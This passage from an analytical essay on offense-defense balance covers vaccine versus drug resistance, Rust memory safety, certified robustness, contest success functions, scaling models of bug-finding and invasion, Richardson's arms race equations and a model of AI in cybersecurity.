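The main replacements depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on these problems from an internal Claude model. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes NIST uses, the attack would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Confidence in the replacements therefore rests on many experts having looked for a fast attack and found none. That is better evidence than most defenses have, but people had similar confidence in RSA before 1994.

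### Why vaccines outlast drugs

Pathogens usually evolve resistance to drugs within years, as *S. aureus* did to penicillin, but most human vaccines still work decades after their introduction. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) argue that vaccines last longer because they act earlier than drugs and on more targets. They reject the explanation that many vaccines target viruses while many drugs target bacteria, because viruses quickly evolve resistance to antiviral drugs and several bacteria have never evolved resistance to a vaccine.

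An infection usually starts with a few pathogens and is far larger by the time the patient feels ill and takes a drug. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, so the infection stays small. In one study of monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold. If one virus in 100 million carries a mutation that would let it escape, an infection of a billion viruses contains about ten of these mutants, but an infection of a million has only a 1% chance of containing any.

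Acting early also removes the advantage of partial resistance. A pathogen that survives a drug slightly longer than other strains has more time to infect other people, but a slightly hardier mutant gains nothing if the immune system clears the infection before it can spread.

Doctors have used zidovudine, an HIV drug, both to treat established infections and to prevent new ones, which makes the effect of timing easier to see. It routinely leads to resistance when given alone to people with established infections, but it cut healthcare workers' risk of infection fivefold when given just after exposure. Kennedy and Read warn, however, that preventive use of a drug can help resistance spread if resistant strains are already present.

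The other difference is that a drug often blocks a single step in a pathogen's chemistry, while a vaccine usually prompts the immune system to attack many sites. After a tetanus booster, a person may have about 100 different antibodies to the toxin, and these differ from one person to the next. Few pathogens have all the mutations they would need to escape so many antibodies, just as few insects can survive two toxins at once.

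Measles fits this argument well. The virus mutates about as fast as similar viruses, and in the laboratory it often escapes a single antibody, but it has not escaped the many antibodies that vaccination produces. Influenza fits less well, because manufacturers have to update its vaccine regularly even though several antibodies are also much harder for it to escape than one. Immunity from earlier infections already favors new variants, so the virus would keep changing even if nobody were vaccinated. The parts of influenza that antibodies recognize also seem to tolerate change better than those of measles. The number of targets probably matters less if the pathogen can alter them and still function.

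The vaccines that did lose effectiveness mostly lacked one of Kennedy and Read's two features:

- The hepatitis B vaccine directs nearly all protection at one site of nine amino acids, and any of several single mutations lets the virus escape.
- Vaccines against Marek's disease kept chickens from falling ill but let the virus multiply and spread, and it undermined two generations of them.
- A vaccine for farmed fish provoked many immune responses, but a single mutation that removed the bacterium's flagella (its swimming tails) defeated many of them at once.

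The comparison between drugs and vaccines may be unfair, because vaccine developers might have succeeded mainly against pathogens that were unlikely to change. HIV and malaria parasites vary a great deal, and vaccines against them have been very hard to develop. Kennedy and Read acknowledge this possible bias but suggest that vaccines' early action and multiple targets could also explain the difference.

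### Memory-safe programming languages

In the programming languages C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves. A mistake can let a program write past the end of the space reserved for some data, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. If defenders fix each mistake as they find it, attackers can still look for another. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler rejects code that breaks its memory rules, and a running program stops if it tries to go outside the space reserved for a list. Google (2025) says that this "eliminates entire classes of memory-safety vulnerabilities by design".

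Google's Android operating system provides the longest public record of the results. Memory errors once accounted for over 60% of its high-severity vulnerabilities, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory unsafety*. Google then focused on writing new code in safer languages. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

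Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" for operations the compiler can't check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and one of them nearly caused Android's first Rust memory-safety vulnerability. Google fixed the error before release, and another of Android's protections would have kept attackers from exploiting it.

From this one error in about 5 million lines, Vander Stoep estimates that Rust has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One error is a small sample, but even if the expected count were five or six, Rust's rate would be only about 1 per million lines. A more serious problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

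Using Rust also seems to save defenders work. Engineers at Google roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. Defenders therefore have little reason to abandon Rust, whereas the filter in the first section was no longer worth running once attackers had adapted.

Google's figures count flaws in code rather than attacks, so they cannot show which flaws attackers turned to next. Attackers certainly have other options, since more than four fifths of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors and much C and C++ code remains. Vander Stoep argues that memory errors are unusually powerful because attackers can chain them together to get past other protections. If so, attackers who switch to other flaws may do less damage, but testing that would require data on attacks.

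### Certified robustness

Most of the machine-learning defenses in the second section lost their value when someone found a better attack. Even adversarial training lost a few points. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for a simple method. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and reports the most common label. An attacker who alters the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new set of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so only a limited share of the votes can change.

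Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of votes for the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. No change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and votes split 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.64. (In practice the defender estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty.)

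The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, the set of larger photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers every change up to the given size.

| Size of change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
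| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognize. Accuracy on unaltered images falls by 23 percentage points from the first row to the last, and at the larger size the proof covers only about one image in eight.

These limits are also small. A change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 out of 255 each. The second section's usual rule for small images allowed the attacker to alter every pixel value by that much. A typical ImageNet classifier takes about 150,000 pixel values as input, so the same rule would permit a change of size 12, four times the largest in the table.

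The proof gives no guarantee for changes larger than $R$. Cohen and colleagues show that for any such change, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A particular classifier may well resist larger changes, but one can't prove that from the vote shares alone. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on guarantees for limits of other shapes. An attacker who rotates the picture or covers part of it can easily exceed a limit on small changes, and one who breaks into the computer running the classifier doesn't need to alter the picture.

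### Judging durability in advance

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a new defense.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does it remove a class of attack or only known instances? | Rust prevents most memory errors | A patch fixes one error |
| Does evasion become costly faster than defense does? | Each key bit doubles the search | A cheap workaround beats the fraud filter |
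| How many independent changes does evasion need? | Measles would have to escape many antibodies | One mutation is enough for hepatitis B |
| Do other routes stay open? | The polio vaccine covers every known type of the virus | Pneumococcal vaccines leave out some types of the bacterium |

The number of changes an attacker needs matters most when none of them helps until all are in place. If each change succeeds once in a million tries, making three changes takes about three million tries when the attacker can make them one at a time, but a billion billion when all three must happen at once. Bacteria crossed the MEGA-plate because a small gain in resistance was enough to let them grow into the next band.

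Open routes can cancel a good answer to the other three questions. Once vaccines had suppressed the pneumococcal types they targeted, other types became more common. Kennedy and Read leave this out of their argument because the vaccine still works against its targets, but a patient cares about the total amount of disease. If an attacker can reach the same goal by $n$ routes with costs $C_1,\dots,C_n$, the cost that matters is

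$$C = \min(C_1,\dots,C_n).$$

Suppose an attacker can read a company's messages by spending $250,000 on a key search or $5,000 on tricking an employee. Longer keys would not raise the attacker's cost, because tricking an employee would still cost $5,000. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made the same point about quantum attacks in Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026), saying that attackers have little reason to use a quantum computer while unpatched flaws and careless employees remain. Encryption is still worth having in the example, because without it the attacker might read the messages for almost nothing.

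The four questions come from defenses whose history is already known, so they may look more reliable than they are. A proper test would use them to make predictions before opponents have had time to respond. Kennedy and Read (2020) proposed something close to this in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*. They argued that samples already being taken in vaccine trials could help show how likely the virus was to evolve resistance, and that funders could use the results to choose among candidate vaccines.

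## How the balance can reverse as both sides spend more

A longer encryption key takes the defender almost no extra effort but doubles the attacker's work, so encryption gets safer as both sides spend more. Other defenses may get weaker when both budgets grow, or weaker at first and stronger later. Garfinkel and Dafoe use "scaling" to mean the change in the offense-defense balance as both sides' investments grow. Scaling can matter even if neither side invents anything, as when two neighboring countries each double their armies, or when software companies and criminals buy the same bug-finding tool.

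### Two formulas that disagree about scale

Working out what extra spending does requires a contest success function, the formula for the attacker's expected success given what each side invests. Economists also use such formulas for lawsuits, lobbying and sports. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If the attacker invests $A$ and the defender invests $D$, the attacker wins with probability

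$$p = \frac{A^m}{A^m + D^m}.$$

The exponent $m$ sets how much a larger investment helps. When $m$ is close to zero, the outcome is nearly random whatever each side spends, and when $m$ is very large, the bigger spender nearly always wins.

Only the ratio of $A$ to $D$ matters in this formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference matters:

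$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A-D)}}.$$

The table compares the two, with $m = 1$ and $k = 0.5$.

| Attacker invests | Defender invests | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 62% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 38% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 1% |

If both sides spend ten times as much, the attacker's chance of success stays the same under the ratio form, while under the difference form a modest advantage becomes near certainty for whichever side is ahead. An analyst who picks one of these formulas is therefore assuming, before seeing any data, how scaling affects the outcome. Neither formula can produce a reversal, because when the ratio of spending is fixed, the attacker's chance either stays constant or moves in one direction as spending grows.

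Small changes to a formula can also change which side gains as both spend more. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe a version of the ratio form that allows for a draw by adding a constant to the denominator. If $m$ and the constant are both 1, the attacker's chance of winning is $A/(1+A+D)$, which is 50% when the attacker spends 2 and the defender spends 1, and 65% when they spend 20 and 10. If a draw counts as a failed attack, increasing both sides' spending in proportion favors the attacker.

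Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 which axioms lead to each form. Both forms require that a contest between two parties not depend on what anyone else invests. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's investment by the same number leaves the chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's investment leaves them unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance, and derives a family of formulas that mix them. Because the ratio form assumes that scaling everyone's investment has no effect, a result derived from it can't count as evidence that scaling has no effect.

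One way to choose between the forms is to ask how luck affects performance. Suppose the side that performs better wins, and performance depends on effort and luck. Jia and his co-authors' survey shows that, for suitable distributions of luck, the ratio form results if luck multiplies effort and the difference form if luck adds to it. A storm that sinks a tenth of any fleet has a multiplicative effect, while one that sinks about three ships whatever the fleet's size has an additive effect, which matters less as fleets grow.

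Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He preferred the difference form when the losing side has refuges, information is poor or the winner gets tired. In those conditions a side that spends nothing may still keep something, whereas under the ratio form it loses everything to an opponent who spends anything.

The choice of formula also affects how much each side wants to spend. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to each side and each unit of effort costs 1. With the ratio form and $m = 1$, each side spends 25 at equilibrium and has an expected profit of 25. With the difference form and $k = 0.04$, neither side spends anything and each has an expected profit of 50. If one side values the prize at 400, it spends about 66, and the other side still spends nothing yet has a 7% chance of winning.

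### Measuring the balance at each level of spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe allow any contest success function $F(A,D)$. Success can be a win or loss, or a quantity such as the area an army captures or the number of software flaws an attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe propose two measures of the balance.

Ratio-for-success takes a target level of success $S^*$ and compares the defender's investment with the least the attacker must invest to reach that level:

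$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D) = S^*\}}.$$

Success-from-a-ratio fixes the defender's investment at $R^*$ times the attacker's and asks how well the attacker does:

$$F_{R^*}(D) = F\!\left(\frac{D}{R^*},\,D\right).$$

Both measures rise when attacking gets easier, whereas Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio falls. If an attacker must spend $3 billion to beat a defender who spends $1 billion, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is 3 and ratio-for-success is 1/3.

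Each measure is a function of $D$, so it can change as investments grow. Scaling is offensive if the measure rises with $D$ and defensive if it falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, for cases where the measure rises while investments are low and falls once they are high enough.

### Two sides searching the same software

Their clearest example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people who could fix them don't. A program contains $N$ flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently and at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender has found a share $D/N$ of all the flaws, so the same share of the attacker's finds is useless. As long as neither effort exceeds $N$, the attacker can expect to hold

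$$F(A,D) = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

zero days. With ten flaws and equal effort $x$, this is $x(1 - x/10)$.

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker makes the same effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both leaves the attacker with more zero days. Once the defender has found over half the flaws, the attacker loses more zero days to overlap than it gains as both sides search more. The ratio-for-success in the last column, which is the defender's effort divided by the attacker's, also reverses, rising from 1.6 to 2.5 and then falling.

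But when the balance reverses depends heavily on what counts as success. *The Attack and Defense Games* (Sheremeta, 2019) discusses models in which the attacker needs to break only one target while the defender must hold them all. Suppose one zero day is enough, and each side finds exactly eight of the ten flaws. The attacker has no zero day only if both sides found the same eight. There are 45 possible sets of eight, so the attacker has at least one zero day 98% of the time, exactly as often as when each side finds two. If each side finds nine, the chance is still 90%. This attacker's advantage hardly shrinks until the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

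### Breaking through a front

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion behaves similarly. The attacker can strike at several points along a front, but crowding limits how many troops are useful at each point. To break through, the attacker needs a multiple of the defender's strength there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so at equilibrium it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can to the limit. For example, with ten points, a limit of one unit per point, a required advantage of two to one and $x$ units in each army, the force that gets through is $x(1 - x/5)$, where $x$ is a whole number up to 5. This force rises from 0.8 with one unit each to 1.2 with two or three, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker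 can use there.

Both armies in this model have already chosen their best positions, so the reversal is in the outcome after both sides have adapted to each level of spending. In a much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues (1991), with several dozen parameters, growing forces also help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had been given twice the resources, because cost was a significant reason the Maginot Line stopped where it did.

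### Four conditions for a reversal

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize both models by treating an attack as a choice among many routes, each of which either side can cover to some degree. A route might be a software flaw, a stretch of border or a missile's path. They give four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, but it can also occur without them.

| Condition | What it requires | Bug search | Missiles fired at a ship |
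|---|---|---|---|
| Local defense superiority | The defender stops nearly every attack on a fully covered route | A flaw the defender knows is no longer a zero day | An intercepted missile can't hit |
| Defensive saturation | With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route | The defender can find all ten flaws | Doubtful |
| Gap exploitation | With less investment, the attacker probably has a clear advantage on some route | The two sides find different flaws | Some interceptors miss |
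| Aggregative success | The attack achieves something if any route succeeds and almost nothing if all fail | One zero day is worth having | One hit does damage |

At moderate spending, the attacker has some success by exploiting gaps in the defense. At high spending, the defender can prevent this through saturation, which means covering every possible path of attack. Missile defense probably can't be saturated, because a ship can carry only so many interceptors, and if it fired enough to block every path, they would get in one another's way.

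A simple model shows what happens without saturation. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability $P$, and a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability $Q$. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles, the expected number of hits is

$$Q\,A\,(1-P)^{D/A}.$$

With $P = 0.8$, $Q = 0.5$ and one interceptor per missile, 10 missiles score one hit on average and 100 missiles score ten. The interceptors stop the same share of missiles in both cases, but a ship that can survive one hit may not survive ten. A test that measured only the share stopped would not show this difference.

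Defending drones could coordinate, hover in place and attack several opponents in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that the balance in drone warfare would reverse in favor of the defense as both sides spend more.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The bug-search model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic mechanism. Such changes can still affect the level of spending at which the balance reverses and how far it shifts.

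New flaws have the largest effect on how far it goes. Suppose $b$ new flaws appear each year, a share of roughly $r$ of the existing ones disappears each year as companies retire old software, and each side finds any given flaw at a rate $x$ per year. In the long run, the number of zero days is

$$\frac{b\,x}{(x+r)(2x+r)}.$$

The table uses 100 new flaws a year and software that lasts five years on average ($r = 0.2$).

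| Average time each side needs to find a given flaw | Zero days |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 22 |
| 10 years | 83 |
| 1 year | 38 |
| 5 weeks | 5 |

The number still rises and then falls, but it never reaches zero. Halving the number of new flaws halves every figure in the table, so writing better code helps at any level of searching.

Counting only zero days also hides the effect of slow patching. A zero day stops being one as soon as the defender finds it, but the attacker can still use the flaw on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Suppose a share $h$ of machines stays unpatched, and the attacker values a known flaw at $h$ times an unknown one. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker's total is

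$$x\left(1 - (1-h)\frac{x}{10}\right).$$

If 30% of machines stay unpatched, the total peaks at about 3.6 and falls only to 3 when both sides have found every flaw. If half stay unpatched, it never falls. Finding flaws therefore eventually favors the defender only if fixes reach most machines. A later section on adaptation lags discusses how quickly they do.

For the balance to reverse this way, effort also has to grow on both sides. When each side puts in five units, the attacker is left with 2.5 zero days. Doubling only the attacker's effort raises that number to 5, and doubling only the defender's cuts it to zero. A tool that both sides can buy may still help one more than the other, for instance if the defender can use it on private source code or if the attacker has fewer rules to follow.

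The attacker in this model searches at random and doesn't adapt to the defender. An attacker who knew where the defender was looking would search elsewhere. With ten flaws and five units of effort on each side, it could have five zero days instead of 2.5. With eight units on each side, it could have only two, because the defender would have left only two flaws. The balance still reverses, but the attacker does much better around the peak.

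All the investment in these models happens in a single round. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that the scaling pattern would usually hold with more rounds, but they haven't explored this in depth. The next section covers models that follow a contest over time.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too. If so, finding and fixing flaws does little to reduce the attacker's supply of them, and increased spending on both sides strongly favors the attacker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined how often outsiders rediscover flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it the most sophisticated analysis up to that time and say it supports Rescorla's claim, though not conclusively.

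A low rediscovery rate is consistent with the bug-search model. In the model, the chance that the defender also knows a given flaw the attacker has found is $D/N$, which is small when the defender has found only a small share of the stock. The peak under equal effort comes when that chance is 50%. Rescorla's observation therefore suggests that, when he wrote, software was far to the left of the peak, where more searching on both sides helps the attacker, but it doesn't show that software must stay there.

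Technology often changes the offense-defense balance by creating a new kind of conflict or by changing the contest success function of an existing one. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that it can also change the balance by letting both sides do much more of the same thing, even if the function stays the same. Under their model, cheaper and better tools for automatically finding software flaws should help attackers first, and defenders later if the tools can find most of the flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

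Automation may also make the two sides' discoveries more alike. Two people with different habits will probably find different bugs, while two copies of the same program may find the same ones. If $c$ is the correlation between the two sides' discoveries, the expected number of zero days under equal effort becomes

$$(1-c)\,x\left(1-\frac{x}{N}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the attacker's supply at every level of effort. In the extreme case, both sides find the flaws in the same order, so equal effort leaves the attacker with nothing. But an attacker who searches longer gets every flaw the defender didn't reach. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-run effect of automation is ambiguous and suggest using data on how much automated tools' discoveries overlap.

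Recent evidence from attacks on language models suggests that AI systems can make very different discoveries. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone. With no overlap, they could have found at most three times as many. But overlap may be greater among flaws in ordinary software, where an error such as writing past the end of a list is easier to define.

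Overlap can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose tool A finds 40 flaws in a program, tool B finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. Tool A found a fifth of tool B's flaws, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 200. The two tools have found 80 of them, so about 120 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both tools tend to find the same easy flaws.

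The number of bugs that a new AI tool finds is weaker evidence. Finding many in a mature program shows that earlier searches missed a lot, but not how many are left. If the tool finds few, there may be few left, or it may be unable to find the ones that remain. A better test of whether flaws are running out would be to fix everything the tool found and then search the same code with an equally capable tool of a different design. If they are running out, the second tool should find far fewer.

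It is hard to tell from vulnerability totals alone whether the stock of flaws is being depleted. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell, as one would expect if programmers were adding few new flaws while fixes used up the old ones. But Google had moved much of its new code to safer languages, so the fall doesn't show what more searching would have achieved by itself.

### Estimating a contest success function from real conflicts

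Real data could in principle show which formula is right. Hwang reports that researchers disagree about whether the ratio form or the difference form is more plausible. He proposes a formula that includes both as limiting cases, and fits different formulas to data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War.

The formulas are hard to tell apart because they often make similar predictions. At 2 against 1, they give 67% and 62% in the first table. A researcher would need about 900 such contests for an 80% chance of distinguishing those figures at the usual 5% significance level. At 20 against 10, where the predictions are further apart, a handful of contests would be enough. Researchers therefore need contests with similar ratios of investment but very different scales, and the historical record may not contain many.

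The two forms are also closer in practice than they look, because the ratio form can be rewritten as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\ln A - \ln D)}}.$$

This is the difference form applied to the logarithms of the investments. A researcher who fits a standard logistic regression to spending in dollars assumes that scale matters. Taking logarithms first, which can look like a routine step in preparing the data, replaces that with the assumption that scale doesn't matter.

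Effort is hard to measure too. Jia and colleagues note that researchers have used casualties or troop numbers as substitutes, but morale, intelligence and logistics also affect battles and are hard to count. Errors in measuring effort bias the estimates.

The most serious problem in measuring the balance between attack and defense is that each side chooses its investment in response to the other's. In the earlier example of a guard who protects a bank and a shop, the guard's best schedule gives more time to the bank, but the expected loss from a robbery is the same at either place. A researcher who compared the two losses might conclude that guarding has no effect, although without the guard the expected loss from a robbery at the bank would be 10 instead of 3.75.

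Equilibrium can also remove the variation that a researcher needs. If two sides value the prize equally and have the same costs, they tend to invest the same amount. Under both the ratio and difference forms, each side then has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the values of $m$ and $k$, so a researcher could not learn how the balance scales even from thousands of such contests.

A common remedy is to find something that changes one side's investment but has no other connection with the outcome. Studies of civil conflict have used rainfall in this way. For security spending, a government could give grants to some towns by lottery and compare their outcomes with those of the other towns. Attackers might respond by moving to towns without grants, though, so the comparison would need to account for displacement.

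Another remedy is to discard contests in which earlier results affected later effort. When Hao Jia used professional basketball games to compare contest success functions, he dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after the third quarter, because coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided. He also dropped games after March 31, when some teams already knew whether they would reach the playoffs. Jia and his co-authors recommend removing any contest in which the two sides responded to each other strategically. Plenty of basketball games remain after these exclusions, but the same rule would remove most of the cases that matter from a data set of attacks and defenses.

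## Models of an arms race over time

A dynamic model follows the two sides as each reacts to the other, unlike the single-round models in the last section. It can therefore describe the path an arms race takes, how fast it moves, and whether it settles, all of which affect how much the defender loses during the race.

### Richardson's two equations

The best-known model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of arms of two countries. They change over time according to

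$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k_1y - c_1x + g_1,$$
$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k_2x - c_2y + g_2.$$

The $k$ terms measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The $c$ terms measure restraint, which comes from the fatigue and expense of maintaining one's own arms. The $g$ terms measure grievance and are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) notes that $x$ and $y$ can be different kinds of things, as in the historical race between castle design and siege technology.

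Neither side's arms change when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives an equilibrium at

$$x_0 = \frac{c_2g_1 + k_1g_2}{c_1c_2 - k_1k_2},$$

with a matching formula for $y_0$. To see whether the race settles there, measure each side's distance from equilibrium. The grievances cancel, and each distance is a sum of terms that grow or shrink like $e^{\lambda t}$, where

$$\lambda = \tfrac12\left[-(c_1+c_2) \pm \sqrt{(c_1-c_2)^2 + 4k_1k_2}\,\right].$$

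The race settles if both values of $\lambda$ are negative. The lower one always is. The higher one is negative if the square root is smaller than $c_1+c_2$, and squaring both and canceling leaves

$$c_1c_2 > k_1k_2.$$

The race settles only if the product of the restraint terms ($c$) exceeds the product of the reaction terms ($k$). Suppose both countries start with no arms, and every $c$ and $g$ is 1. If each $k$ is 0.5, the products are 1 and 0.25, so the race settles. If each $k$ is 1.5, the products are 1 and 2.25, so it doesn't.

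| Year | Each side's arms, $k = 0.5$ | Each side's arms, $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 295 |

An arms race can also escalate without limit when neither side has a grievance. For example, $k$ could stay at 1.5 while each $g$ is −1, which means that both countries are content. If each starts with 1.9 units of arms, both disarm completely within six years. If each starts with 2.1, each has about 17 units after ten years and is still building. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's opinion that much of what people condemn as aggression is really defensiveness, which his equations represent as a large $k$ rather than a large $g$.

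The result also depends on what each side reacts to. If each side responds to the gap between the other side's arms and its own, $k_1y$ becomes $k_1(y-x)$, which raises the restraining coefficient on the first side's own arms from $c_1$ to $c_1+k_1$. The second side's coefficient changes in the same way, so the stability condition becomes $(c_1+k_1)(c_2+k_2) > k_1k_2$, which always holds. Richardson thought such rivalry had some effect but couldn't fully explain how countries arm, because arms races do happen.

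### The evidence for Richardson's model

Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, which implies that total spending grows in proportion to its excess over some threshold. The threshold that fits the data is about £195 million. The excess was about £4 million in 1909, then £10, £20, £44 and £94 million, slightly more than doubling each year.

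The fit is very good, but the line has only four points, and its slope gives only the difference between $k$ and $c$. If neither alliance had reacted to the other and each had expanded under pressure from its own arms industry, $k$ would be zero, $c$ would be negative and the line could look the same. Smith raises this problem and adds that two countries may both be reacting to a third.

Later tests have given the model little support. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in data on military spending. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), Richardson himself counted only three great arms races, too few for reliable statistics, and called treating large groups as deterministic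 "a caricature".

The main criticism of the model is that it assumes each side reacts by a fixed rule and never asks whether more arms are worth the cost. Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The Lucas critique from the first section applies because a new weapon or a new government can change the rule. Michael Intriligator showed in 1975 that similar equations can follow from optimal strategies in a nuclear war. The equations may therefore still hold for sides that do stop to think, but their coefficients then depend on each side's goals and weapons.

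Richardson's equations also track only how much each side arms, so working out who gains from the race requires a contest success function as well.

### The adversarial discount

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, a preprint on AI in cybersecurity, supplies both missing parts. The attacker and the defender each choose how much AI to use, weighing the benefit against the cost. With attacker investment $a$ and defender investment $d$, the probability of a breach is

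$$q = \frac{q_0h(a)}{q_0h(a) + (1-q_0)\big(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s\big)}.$$

This is a version of the ratio form of the contest success function. Here $q_0$ is the probability of a breach when neither side uses AI, and $s$ measures how much useful information the defender's sensors provide. The attacker's investment has two effects:

- It makes attacks stronger, through $h(a)$, which starts at 1 and rises with diminishing returns. This happens whether or not the target has any AI defense.
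- It makes the defense weaker, through $\delta(a)$, the effectiveness of each unit of defense, which falls as attackers learn to evade it. This matters only if there is a defense to evade.

The adversarial discount is the share of the defense's original effectiveness that the attacker has removed. For a worked example, let $q_0$ be 20% and $s$ be 1, with

$$h(a)=\sqrt{1+a},\qquad \delta(a)=\frac{1}{1+0.4a}.$$

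Suppose a unit of AI costs the attacker 3.5% of what a breach is worth to it.

| Defender's investment | Attacker's investment | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 (a one-time test) | 8% |
| 2 | 3 (best response) | 21% |
| 0 | 2 (best response) | 30% |

In a test against the old attacks, the defense cuts the breach rate from 20% to 8%. After the attacker responds, the rate rises to 21%, so the adapted value is slightly negative. The defense is still worth having, because without it the attacker would still have adopted AI and the rate would have been 30%. The attacker invests 3 instead of 2 because it now has a defense to wear down.

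### The arms race ratio

Bono's arms race ratio, $R$, compares what one more unit of investment would do for each side. It divides the rise in breach probability from a little more attack by the fall from a little more defense. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$R = \frac{h'(a)\,\big(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s\big)}{h(a)\,\delta(a)\,s} + \frac{|\delta'(a)|\,d}{\delta(a)}.$$

The first term comes from stronger attacks and the second from weaker defenses. When $R$ is below 1, an extra unit of defense has a larger effect than an extra unit of attack.

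Before the attacker has invested anything, the example has an attack effectiveness $h'(0)$ of 0.5, a defense effectiveness $\delta(0)$ of 1 and an erosion rate of 0.4. This gives

$$R = 0.5(1+d) + 0.4d = 0.5 + 0.9d.$$

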